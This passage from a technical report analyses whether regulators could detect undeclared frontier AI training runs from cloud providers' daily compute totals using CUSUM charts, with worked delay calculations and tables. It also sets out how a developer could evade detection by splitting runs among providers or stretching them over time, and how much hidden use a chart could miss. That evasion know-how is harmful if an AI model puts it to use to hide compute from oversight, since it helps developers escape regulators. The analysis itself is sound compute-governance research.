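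Positive correlation between days makes false alarms more frequent. The chart with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 must raise an alarm if seven consecutive days exceed the baseline by a total of more than 8.5 standard deviations, whatever the order of the high days, because subtracting seven allowances of 0.5 from 8.5 leaves 5. If the days are independent, the chance that a given seven-day total is that high is about 1 in 1,500. If each day has a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, and the correlation halves with each further day, high days cluster and the chance rises to about 1 in 51, even though the daily readings have the same mean and standard deviation. An operator who set the threshold for independent days would therefore see many more false alarms than the theoretical average time between them implies.

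Industry has known about this problem for decades. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites a series of studies in which charts designed for independent readings gave seriously misleading results on autocorrelated data. If the operator raises the threshold to compensate, the detection delay grows. For a high threshold and a daily correlation of φ, the delay is multiplied by roughly (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 at φ = 0.5 and 19 at φ = 0.9.

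### A few very large jobs

Job sizes in real clusters are extremely uneven. In Google's 2019 trace, Tirmazi and colleagues found that the top 1% of jobs consumed over 99% of resources. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes the same pattern in a cluster where a single organisation develops language models. In that cluster, 77% of jobs ran on one machine, but jobs on more than 17 machines took over 70% of GPU time. Daily totals therefore can't be assumed to follow a bell curve, as they roughly would if a fleet ran many thousands of small, unrelated jobs whose starts and stops mostly cancelled out.

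Total use jumps when a large job starts and falls sharply when it ends, so high readings are more common than a bell curve predicts, and they last as long as the job does. The largest generative-AI job in the ASI trace used over 2,000 high-end chips at once and consumed more than 800,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 days at that size. In a fleet as large as Alibaba's with an ordinary daily variation of 2%, a lawful job like this would shift the total by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which a CUSUM chart might well detect. An undeclared run at the 10^26 threshold would need at least 100 times as many chip-hours.

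The end of a large job is hard to forecast too. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs that users cancelled took up more than 70% of GPU time. The engineers watched training progress and cancelled a run once it stopped improving.

Compute use in different clusters tends to rise and fall together, so adding up many clusters smooths the total less than it would if they varied independently. Meiyi Li removed slow trends from the ASI series and found that the standard deviation of the whole fleet was 1.76 times what it would be with independent clusters. Measured in standard deviations, the same run is therefore a smaller shift by that factor, and by the simple formula it takes about three times as long to detect. Time of day, day of the week and changes in capacity account for only about a third of the excess variance. Meiyi Li suggests that model releases, maintenance or simultaneous job submissions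 may explain the rest, but the public data are not enough to confirm this.

### Growth and other lawful steps

Between the first and last weeks of the ASI trace, the fleet's estimated power demand rose by 39%. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days would need about 38,000 H100 chips, or about a quarter of the fleet by number. Half a year of ordinary growth was therefore larger than the increase a regulator would be trying to detect.

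A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline would raise repeated false alarms at this rate of growth. Spread evenly, 39% in six months is about 0.18% a day. In the previous section's invented fleet, whose daily use averages 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 20, this adds almost a tenth of a standard deviation each day. Even with no random variation, the running sum would pass 5 on day 16. If the operator reset the sum to zero but kept the old baseline, the next alarm would come within days. Alibaba's growth actually came in steps as new capacity arrived, and the chart is designed to detect sudden, lasting steps.

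Changes in software can also move use up or down. Alibaba's users were reluctant to adopt one non-Nvidia chip until the company released software that made it faster. After that, guaranteed jobs requested 2.5 times as many of those chips. The number of chips serving language models by one newer technique grew from 1,041 to 3,841 over the trace. Tom's Hardware reports that an Alibaba system for sharing chips among models cut the number needed to serve dozens of them from 1,192 to 213. A drop like this could hide an undeclared run, because a run started on the freed chips would only bring total use back to its old level.

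### The capacity ceiling

Monitoring total use can produce too few alarms as well as too many. When a fleet is full, a new run has to take chips from other work, so total use cannot rise.

Alibaba's cluster is close to full by design. Customers with guaranteed access hold 68% of the chips on average. Li, Yang and colleagues describe a scheduler that lends idle chips to low-priority jobs at a discount, which raises the share in use to 93% and leaves about 10,900 of the 155,410 chips free. If a guaranteed job needs the chips back, the scheduler evicts the low-priority job, on average within 13 seconds. A run on 38,000 chips could therefore add at most 10,900 to the number in use, and the other 27,000 would come from jobs that stopped or had to wait. The usable room is smaller still, because the free chips are scattered across the network. When all the chips for a job had to be under one network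 switch, the cluster could not fit a single 128-chip job on its free A100 or L20 chips.

The trace contains signs of this displacement. Meiyi Li found that, within a cluster, the combined variation of the different types of work was only 0.65 times what it would be if they varied independently. One type tends to shrink when another grows, as one would expect when they compete for a limited number of chips. Limited capacity also reduced variation in the simulations in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), where the daily cycle in a facility's power use faded at high utilisation because the servers were already saturated.

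A provider could partly solve the problem by also charting evictions and waiting times, which should rise when a large run displaces other work. Those records would not reveal a customer switching its own chips from inference to training, because the switch takes no chips from other customers.

Weighting each hour by how hard the chip worked might reveal a switch from inference to training. Alibaba's median online-inference job kept the chip's processing units busy only 6% of the time, and training jobs had the highest utilisation of any type, so a weighted total would rise if those chips began to train a model. But this measure needs readings from individual machines, which not every provider keeps, and it would also change for innocent reasons, such as better software or a busier chatbot. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found similarly low utilisation on a university cluster of 319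 GPUs, where half of all jobs averaged below 5%, so the hours allocated can far exceed the hours of real work.

### Adjusting the baseline

Statisticians have standard remedies for most of these problems, and each one gives up some ability to detect a run.

Seasonal adjustment is the simplest option. The operator compares each Monday with earlier Mondays, and so on through the week. This makes the baseline less certain, because 60 days of history contain only eight or nine of each weekday. If the days are independent, the standard error of each weekday's average is about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 0.13 standard deviations for a single average over all 60 days. Adjusting for holidays and annual sales requires several years of data, and the fleet will have changed greatly in that time.

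To deal with autocorrelation, the operator can forecast each day's total from the days before and chart the forecast errors, which are independent if the forecasting model is right. But the forecast quickly adapts to the run. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, work through the simplest case, in which each day's expected departure from the mean is φ times the departure of the day before. On the first day of a run, the forecast error contains the entire rise. From the second day on, the forecast takes account of the previous day's higher total, so only a fraction 1 − φ of the rise remains in the error, which is half at φ = 0.5 and a tenth at φ = 0.9.

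Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, simulated how much autocorrelation slows detection. They used a weighted-average chart whose performance they consider virtually identical to CUSUM's, with a false alarm every 500 readings on average. A step of half the standard deviation of the forecast errors took 28 readings to detect without autocorrelation and 354 at φ = 0.9. For a step of one standard deviation of the daily totals themselves, with an average of 1,000 days between false alarms, Siegmund's formula gives delays of about 10 days for independent readings, 25 days at φ = 0.5 and roughly 90 days, the length of a typical large run, at φ = 0.9.

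Larsen and colleagues built a test that recovers some of this if the run starts abruptly. It looks for one large error followed by many small ones. For large steps in strongly autocorrelated data, it was up to about 30 times faster than the best-tuned CUSUM chart. For steps smaller than one standard deviation, CUSUM was up to a third faster. A developer who added chips to the run a few at a time would not produce the large first error that this test looks for.

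Forecasting also makes the chart more sensitive to estimation errors. Chin and Apley calculated that an error of 0.01 in an estimated autocorrelation of 0.9 can change the variance of a chart tuned to small steps by about 20%. If the estimate is too low, the variance rises and false alarms become more frequent.

Charting the share of installed chips in use, instead of total use, corrects for growth but also hides an undeclared run on new chips. New chips raise both use and capacity, so the steps they cause in total use largely disappear. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, 93,000 of them in use, and installs 38,000 more for a customer who secretly trains a model on all of them. Total use rises by 41%, but the share in use rises only from 93% to 95%. Such cases are not unusual, because the largest runs often get a cluster of their own.

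Subtracting declared training runs removes the largest lawful jumps in compute use. The provider should subtract the hours its own meters recorded, not the hours the developer declared, because a developer who declares 30,000 chips and uses 20,000 could otherwise hide a run on the other 10,000. However, this requires the provider to look up individual customers' records, and an outside inspector who receives only the remainder has to trust that the provider subtracted the right amount. Any error in the subtraction also appears in full in the charted series.

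Letting the baseline keep relearning from recent data accounts for growth, new software and changing customers all at once, but it is the most dangerous adjustment because the baseline can also learn to treat an undeclared run as normal. At TX-Gaia, the average number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to about 350 in mid-May 2021 and stayed up. Yao and colleagues trained a forecasting model mostly on data from before the rise and tested it in August and September. Its day-ahead forecasts came with ranges that should have contained 90% of the actual readings, but contained only 63.4%. Correcting the ranges with the forecast errors of the latest 14 days raised this to 87.3%. Another model, which took the previous 24 hours as an input, reached 87.6% without any correction. These are good results for a grid operator who wants accurate forecasts, but if the extra 100 GPUs had been an undeclared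 run, both methods would have come to treat it as normal.

The same thing happens to a CUSUM chart that uses the average of the previous 14 days as its baseline. With a fixed baseline, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 10 days to detect a run that adds one standard deviation. With the moving baseline, the apparent rise shrinks every day and is gone after two weeks. Apart from random variation, the running sum peaks at 2, well below the threshold of 5, and then falls.

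A slow rise is even harder to detect. When use grows steadily, the 14-day average lags the current level by 7.5 days' growth, so a developer can add up to a fifteenth of a standard deviation a day without making the chart's average step positive. After 90 days, the run would be using six standard deviations' worth of chips, or 12% of total use in the invented fleet. A longer window makes slow rises easier to detect, but lawful growth then causes more alarms. An operator can't distinguish a slowly growing run from a slow expansion using the totals alone, so keeping a fixed baseline requires outside information about why use is growing, such as chip delivery records and signed contracts.

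### What the public traces leave out

Li, Yang and colleagues note that the largest foundation models, which matter most here, train on dedicated clusters with the newest hardware, which the ASI trace does not cover. A provider that hosts such clusters will see lawful jumps in compute use far bigger than any in the public data. Acme and SAKURAONE do record language-model development, but on clusters of a few thousand chips or with a single tenant.

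Alibaba's cluster also serves the company's own departments. A commercial cloud sells reserved capacity to outside companies, whose use may follow funding rounds, product launches and contract dates. We can't tell from an internal cluster how much this adds to the variation, or whether thousands of unrelated customers make the total steadier. Tirmazi and colleagues found that even Google's own clusters varied a great deal from one another.

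The traces are also short. None of those in the table covers a full year, and the public ASI data number the days without giving dates, so researchers cannot match a jump to a holiday or a product launch. Outsiders can therefore only guess the baseline variation at Amazon, Microsoft or Google's cloud business today. It could plausibly be well below 2% of daily use or several times that. Depending on where it falls in that range, a chart could raise an alarm within days or fail to raise one before the run ends.

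## A worked calculation: finding one large run in a provider's total

No commercial provider has published its daily totals, so the chart's performance on a large cloud fleet has to be estimated. The steps are to work out how many chips a run needs, compare that number with the fleet's ordinary daily variation, and use Siegmund's formula to calculate the average detection delay.

The calculation assumes that daily variation is independent and normally distributed, that the baseline is known, and that the run starts at full size on idle or new chips. Real fleets don't fully meet these conditions, so the delays below are close to the shortest a provider could achieve.

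### From FLOP to standard deviations

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,500 chips for 90 days. The earlier figure of 38,000 chips is based on 34% utilisation.

Suppose one million H100-equivalents are in use on an average day, so the run raises the total by 3.25%. If the total has a standard deviation of 3%, the shift size δ is 3.25/3, or about 1.1. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, the chart produces one false alarm every 938 days on average. It detects the run after about nine days, a tenth of the way through.

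The next table gives the average delay in days for the same run and chart, with other fleet sizes and amounts of daily variation.

| Chips at work (H100-equivalents) | Run's share of the total | 1% variation | 3% variation | 5% variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6.5% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 million | 3.25% | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| 2 million | 1.6% | 5 | 32 | 90 |
| 5 million | 0.65% | 22 | 177 | 330 |

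The delay depends on fleet size and percentage variation only through their product, which is the standard deviation in chips. One million chips at 5% and five million at 1% both have a standard deviation of 50,000 chips, so both have a delay of 22 days. The longest delays occur because the training run adds less to the running sum each day than the allowance of 0.5 subtracts. The sum then has no upward trend, and an alarm depends on a chance series of high days.

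### A run at the EU threshold

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 3,250 chips for 90 days. In the fleet of one million chips with 3% variation, it raises the total by 0.11 standard deviations. The same chart takes 389 days on average to raise an alarm. The chance of an alarm during the 90 days is about 21%, compared with 9% if there were no run, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a run.

An operator who expected such a small shift could lower the allowance to 0.054 and raise the threshold to 18.8, which keeps the false-alarm rate the same. The average delay would then fall to about 217 days, still more than twice the length of the run. With 1% variation, a chart designed for the shift would take 57 days to detect it.

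A shorter run on more chips would be easier to detect. If the same 10^25 operations ran on 32,500 chips, they would take nine days, and the alarm would come, on average, at about the time the run ended. But developers have tended to make runs longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this.

### Growth is larger than the signal

A fleet that grows 2.3-fold in a year gains 3.25% in 14 days, so ordinary expansion adds the equivalent of a 10^26 run every two weeks. Recent growth has been faster. Jason Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, a fleet gains 3.25% in 12 days and 27% during a 90-day run. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A provider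 growing that fast would gain 3.25% in about eight days.

An operator could forecast this growth and subtract it, but small errors in the forecast would look like runs. Suppose the baseline assumes 2.6-fold annual growth and the fleet actually grows 2.96-fold. After 90 days, the total is 3.25% above the baseline even with no hidden run. In a fleet of ten million chips, where the run is only 0.325% of the total, the fleet would only have to grow 2.63-fold for the error to look like a run.

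Public estimates of growth are far less precise than that. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Luke Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures measure different things over different periods, and neither describes a particular provider.

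To correct for a provider's growth, an outside inspector would need its installation records almost as soon as the provider made them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an existing US rule. Certain data centres that the US government has approved to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A fleet growing 2.6-fold a year would expand by 61% between reports.

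New chips also arrive in large batches. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, at two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. On average, that is enough for a 10^26 run every day and a half. The chips take weeks or months to install, and the date a new server hall starts running can affect the total more than anything a single customer does.

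### Fleets at the end of 2026

One million chips is now a small fleet for a major provider. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About four million of them were running if chips enter use three months after they are sold, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes in its main scenario.

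Epoch AI estimates that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together held 71% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Google's five million and Meta's 2.3 million leaves about 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, an average of 2.3 million each. With the same three-month lag, about 1.8 million would have been running at each company, though the three fleets are unlikely to be equal in size.

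If these fleets grew at the world rate of 2.6-fold during 2026, Google now has about ten million H100-equivalents running, and the other three average about five million. The delays below are for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Each chart uses the best allowance for the shift it has to detect, and all produce one false alarm every 938 days. The last column gives the smallest 90-day run that the chart would detect, on average, by day 45, halfway through the run.

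| Fleet | Chips running (H100-equivalents) | Delay in days at 1%, 3% and 5% variation | Smallest run found by day 45, at 3% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large single site | 700,000 | 1, 5, 12 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle (average), end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 4, 23, 49 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google, end of 2025 | 4 million | 14, 73, 140 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle (average), end of 2026 | 5 million | 20, 98, 180 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
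| Google, end of 2026 | 10 million | 57, 217, 342 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

With 3% variation, a chart on Google's whole fleet would have taken 73 days to detect the run a year ago and would take 217 days now, because the fleet has grown while the run has stayed the same size. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP therefore becomes harder to enforce with this method every year, even if the provider's data get no noisier.

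The provider could shorten the detection delay by charting only part of its compute. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, so a chart for that division alone would cover about five million chips. The delay would fall from 217 days to 98, which is still longer than the run.

### Runs in 2026

The largest runs are well above the American threshold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run that size would need about 163,000 H100s for 90 days. A chart on a fleet of ten million with 3% variation would detect it in about 27 days. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is faster than the fleets have grown. If that continues, the largest runs will become easier to detect in a provider's total.

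But a model can now be among the most capable without one of the largest training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This Chinese news report summarises an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and a colleague's post. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, because better algorithms now contribute more to capability than extra training compute does.

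The online commentator backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If the second guess is right, that run would need nearly half a million H100s for 90 days, and a chart on Google's whole fleet would detect it in about five days, compared with 57 days for a run of 3 × 10^26.

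Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for the reporting threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP, 机器之心 reports. That threshold may better match what smaller runs can now produce, but a fleet-wide chart could not detect most of the newly covered runs. It could find a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP by day 45 only if daily variation were below about 0.8% in a fleet of one million chips, 0.17% in a fleet of five million and 0.08% in a fleet of ten million.

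### Charting each site separately

The same run is easier to detect in a smaller total. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites, running or under construction, amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents. That averages about 200,000 per site. At a site of that size with 3% variation, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would raise the total by 1.6%, or 0.54 standard deviations, and a chart would detect it in about 27 days.

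Using 60 charts produces more false alarms. Raising the thresholds until all 60 together produce only one every 938 days lengthens the detection delay to about 55 days, but the alarm would still come during the run.

A single site's total probably varies by more than 3%. A site has fewer jobs to average over, and a customer who rents the whole site can double or halve its total in a day. Sites are also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Site charts are still the most promising version of the method for runs near 10^25, if the developer keeps the run at one site.

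### How much the assumptions matter

The number format used in training is an important uncertainty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is twice the 16-bit speed used above. A developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would need half as many chips. Using newer chips can increase the number of H100-equivalents a run occupies. Nesov puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, so a 16-bit run on Rubin chips would occupy 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents as it would on H100s.

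The next table varies one assumption at a time for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The starting case assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 90 days of training, 40% utilisation and 3% variation. Every chart uses the best allowance for its shift.

| Change | Delay in a fleet of 1 million | Delay in a fleet of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 days | 217 days |
| Half as many chips (8-bit arithmetic, or a 180-day run) | 27 | 390 |
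| 30% utilisation | 6 | 160 |
| One false alarm in 26 years instead of 2.6 | 13 | 530 |
| Percentage variation shrinks with the square root of fleet size | 9 | 53 |

The last row matters most for large providers. If a fleet of ten million consisted of ten independent fleets of one million, much of their variation would cancel out, and the total would vary by about 0.95% instead of 3%. Use of Alibaba's clusters tended to rise and fall together, so the detection delay for a real fleet is probably between 53 and 217 days. Correlation from one day to the next would lengthen every delay in the table.

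A 10^26 run in a fleet of one million chips is detectable in time under every change in the table, and would still be with daily variation as high as 8%. A 10^25 run in a fleet of several million chips is not detectable in time under any of them, because its signal is too small for any plausible change in utilisation or number format to make up the difference. For 10^26 runs at today's largest providers, the result depends on daily variation, which only those providers know. The average alarm comes by day 45 if daily variation is below about 1.7% in a fleet of five million, or below about 0.8% in a fleet of ten million. Regardless of daily variation, a 10^26 run is equivalent to less than two weeks of growth in any fleet of a million chips or more that grows as fast as the world's.

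This arithmetic does not apply to a developer that trains on chips it already keeps busy. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and devoted roughly half of its compute that year to research and training. A 10^26 run would occupy less than 4% of that half. OpenAI, or any lab of similar size, could make room for the run by pausing other experiments.

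## Models of runs split among accounts, providers and periods

In the worked calculation, the whole run counted toward one provider's total. A developer trying to avoid notice could split the run among several accounts or providers, or spread it over a longer period. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transfer into pieces too small for the bank to report.

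Dividing a run among accounts at one provider does not affect a chart of total use, because a thousand accounts with about 32 chips each raise the total as much as one account with 32,500. Customer-level accounting requires evidence that the thousand accounts belong together. Splitting a run among providers or over time weakens the signal by an amount that can be calculated from the formulas for detection delay.

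### Dividing a run among providers

Suppose that m providers have equal fleets whose daily totals vary independently with the same standard deviation, σ. A run that would raise one provider's total by δ standard deviations raises each total by only δ/m standard deviations if the developer divides it equally among them. The sum of the m totals still rises by the full δσ. Because the daily variations partly cancel, the sum's standard deviation is only √m × σ, so the pooled shift is δ/√m standard deviations of the sum.

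The detection delay is roughly proportional to 1/δ², so splitting a run among m providers multiplies the delay by about m² if each provider keeps its own chart, and by about m if someone charts their combined use.

The next table applies Siegmund's formula to a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Each provider has one million H100-equivalents in use and 3% daily variation. Every chart uses the best allowance for its shift and produces one false alarm every 938 days.

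| Providers | Extra chips at each | Shift at each (δ/m) | Delay of one provider's chart | Pooled shift (δ/√m) | Delay of pooled chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,500 | 1.08 | 9 days | 1.08 | 9 days |
| 2 | 16,250 | 0.54 | 27 | 0.77 | 16 |
| 4 | 8,125 | 0.27 | 73 | 0.54 | 27 |
| 8 | 4,063 | 0.14 | 172 | 0.38 | 45 |

The simple rule overstates the delay for small shifts, so the delays grow more slowly than it predicts. Even so, a run split among eight providers would usually end before a given provider's chart raised an alarm, while the pooled chart would raise one halfway through the run.

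The comparison is slightly inaccurate for the separate charts. Four of them together produce four times as many false alarms as one pooled chart. If the operators raise the thresholds until the four together produce one false alarm every 938 days, each chart takes 108 days on average to detect its share of the run. But investigators would act on the first alarm from any of the four, which comes after about 58 days by the same approximation. Pooling therefore cuts the delay for a four-way split roughly in half, from 58 days to 27.

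A more sophisticated way of combining the data would not shorten the delay much. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) gives a lower limit on the delay when false alarms are very rare and the series are independent. The limit is about 2 ln(ARL0) divided by the product of the number of affected series and the square of the shift in each. With m affected series and a shift of δ/m in each, it is 2m ln(ARL0)/δ², which is m times the delay for an undivided run. Adding up equal providers' totals already achieves this limit.

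### When pooling helps and when it doesn't

A pooled chart is slower than separate charts if the developer keeps the run at one provider. In the four-provider example, the pooled total rises by 32,500 chips whether or not the developer splits the run, so the pooled chart takes 27 days to detect it either way. With the whole run at one provider, that provider's own chart would take nine days. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) draws the same distinction for running sums. Adding the sums works best when a change affects all or nearly all the series, and watching the largest sum works best when it affects one or a few.

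Chan compared detection rules in simulations with 100 series. Each rule averaged 5,000 readings between false alarms, and each affected series rose by one standard deviation. When the change affected one series, a rule based on the largest score detected it in 25.5 readings, and a rule based on the sum of all the running sums took 53.2. When it affected all 100, the largest-score rule took 7.2 readings and the sum took 3.0. A rule that gives little weight to series with low scores did well in both cases, taking 26.8 readings for one series and 1.1 for all 100. The delays fall steeply because each additional affected series in the simulation has a full-sized rise, whereas a developer who splits a run divides the same amount of compute among more series.

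Inspectors don't know in advance whether a developer will split a run, so they could keep a chart for each provider and another for the sum. If the five charts together raise one false alarm every 938 days, the detection delay in the four-provider example is about 12 days for an undivided run and at most 38 days for a run split equally among the providers. These delays seem acceptable for a method that covers both cases.

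Correlated demand is a more serious problem. If the daily totals of every pair of providers have correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], and splitting multiplies the delay by about m[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. This factor rises from m at ρ = 0 to m² at ρ = 1, where pooling gains nothing. For four providers with a correlation of 0.3, the pooled delay rises from 27 days to 44. Correlation between Alibaba's clusters made the fleet's standard deviation 1.76 times what it would have been with independent clusters. If four providers were correlated that strongly, the pooled delay would be about 62 days.

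Separate providers may be less correlated than clusters within one company, which share users and schedules. But a popular model release or a public holiday would affect all of them. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) notes that earlier work on several simultaneous series left out correlated noise, even though it matters in practice. The paper proves that, despite correlation, acting on the first alarm from a set of separate CUSUM charts is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare. However, the proof is for detecting the earliest of several changes, which is a different problem from detecting an evenly divided run. An operator could remove shared movements by comparing each provider with the others, but this would also remove the signal of a run spread evenly among them.

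The providers would also have to agree to share their figures. Each could keep its daily total secret and send the inspectorate only its running sum, which is close to zero on most days and reveals little about its business. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) describes schemes in which each sensor sends a statistic it has computed locally, and some that drop small values before adding up the rest. These schemes are meant to save bandwidth, which hardly matters for one figure a day, but sending only the running sum would also protect commercial secrets. The inspectorate would lose some sensitivity, because a running sum contains less information than the daily totals used to calculate it.

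Pooling the providers' data cannot offset the detection delay caused by large fleets. If the four providers each had five million chips in use, about the average for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, one provider's chart would take 98 days to detect the undivided run. The pooled chart would take 217 days, whether or not the developer split the run.

### Stretching a run over time

A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. Making a run s times as long divides the shift by s and multiplies the detection delay by about s², so the delay takes up a larger share of the run as s grows. The table shows the result for the same run at a single provider with one million chips and 3% variation.

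| Length of run | Extra chips | Delay with one false alarm in 2.6 years | Delay with one in 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,500 | 9 days (10% of the run) | 13 days (14%) |
| 180 days | 16,250 | 27 (15%) | 43 (24%) |
| 360 days | 8,125 | 73 (20%) | 133 (37%) |
| 720 days | 4,063 | 172 (24%) | 385 (53%) |

In a fleet this small, stretching out a run would not by itself prevent an alarm, but it would make the alarm less convincing. With one false alarm every 2.6 years on average, there is a 54% chance of at least one in 720 days even if nobody is hiding a run, so an investigator would have good reason to doubt an alarm that came well into such a period. Choosing the lower false-alarm rate in the last column fixes this, but then the two-year run is more than half finished when the alarm comes.

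A developer who stretches out a training run also risks falling behind rivals. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months, and note that about 100 days is typical. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a rival who started when an 18-month run ended could match it with about a fifth of the compute. They consider monitoring successful if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more, because the state of the art would have advanced by then.

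That argument addresses the risk of a hidden run reaching the frontier. It is weaker if the concern is a fixed level of capability, because as compute needs fall, a run below the reporting threshold would eventually be able to reach that level.

### How much undeclared use can go unnoticed

A chart that raises no alarm still puts an upper limit on the excess over the baseline. If the running sum never passes h, the excess in any period of T days is at most kT + h standard deviations, because the running sum is always at least as large as the total excess since any earlier day minus the allowance k for each day since.

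With k = 0.5 and h = 5, if 90 days pass without an alarm, the total excess over those days is at most 50 standard deviations. In the fleet of one million chips with 3% variation, that is 1.5 million chip-days, or half of a 10^26 FLOP run. The excess includes ordinary variation as well as any hidden run, so a run could be somewhat larger than this if other customers used less than usual. If ordinary variation is independent from day to day and the developer does not adjust the run in response to the fleet's totals, a 90-day run of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP would avoid an alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever its daily pattern.

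A smaller allowance gives a tighter limit. The chart with k = 0.054 and h = 18.8 has the same false-alarm rate, but its limit for 90 days is 24 standard deviations. The difference is much greater over a full year, when its limit is 39 standard deviations, compared with 188 for the chart with the larger allowance.

No choice of k and h reduces the limit to zero, and the limit grows with the size of the fleet. In a fleet of ten million chips with the same percentage variation, the 5% guarantee applies only to runs of 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP or more, which is larger than any known training run. Splitting a run among providers also raises the limit. Four separate charts, each with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would together allow 200 of one provider's standard deviations over 90 days, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP, while one pooled chart would allow 100, enough for one such run.

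Engineers who protect industrial equipment use similar limits. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculate how far an intruder who falsifies sensor readings could push a system, such as a chemical reactor, without raising an alarm on a CUSUM chart. They use this maximum to measure the detector's quality. Inspectors who watch for slow diversion of nuclear material face a similar limit. After a quarter without alarms, a compute regulator can say that undeclared use was probably below some number of chip-hours, then judge whether a run of that size would matter.

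### Comparing individual jobs across providers

Seferis and Fist propose a more detailed method that starts from records of individual jobs. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training and that each can measure a job's chips, duration, network traffic and data transfers without reading its code. Providers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, with customer names replaced by codes.

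The method first classifies a job as training if the customer declares it or if it passes all three thresholds for total operations, operations per second and traffic between machines. A job that passes only one or two is "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because a hidden run might be split into many parts. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested threshold is 10^24, which is about 325 H100s running for 90 days on the previous section's assumptions.

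A second procedure then looks for suspicious jobs from the same customer that could be parts of the same training run. For every period, it adds up the compute of jobs that follow one another, of jobs that run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data, and of combinations of both. It marks the customer for inspection if a sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the rate of computation is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

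They consider three kinds of evasion and argue that the method would detect each of them, though they report no experiments.

- A developer may divide a run into consecutive jobs, perhaps at different providers. The procedure measures the combined rate of computation, which is the same whether the run is one job or ten.
- A developer may run parts in parallel under different accounts or at different providers. The parts have to exchange updates to the model's parameters, so the procedure can link them through their traffic.
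- A developer may disguise training as some other kind of work. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity. It cannot reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs, so the job still passes the thresholds.

They conclude that detection is likely feasible because providers already collect most of the necessary data and the method needs no new hardware. This is plausible for a customer whose identity is known. But the second procedure starts from one customer's jobs, so accounts under different names must be traced to the same owner before their jobs can be added together. Detection in those cases depends heavily on the identity checks.

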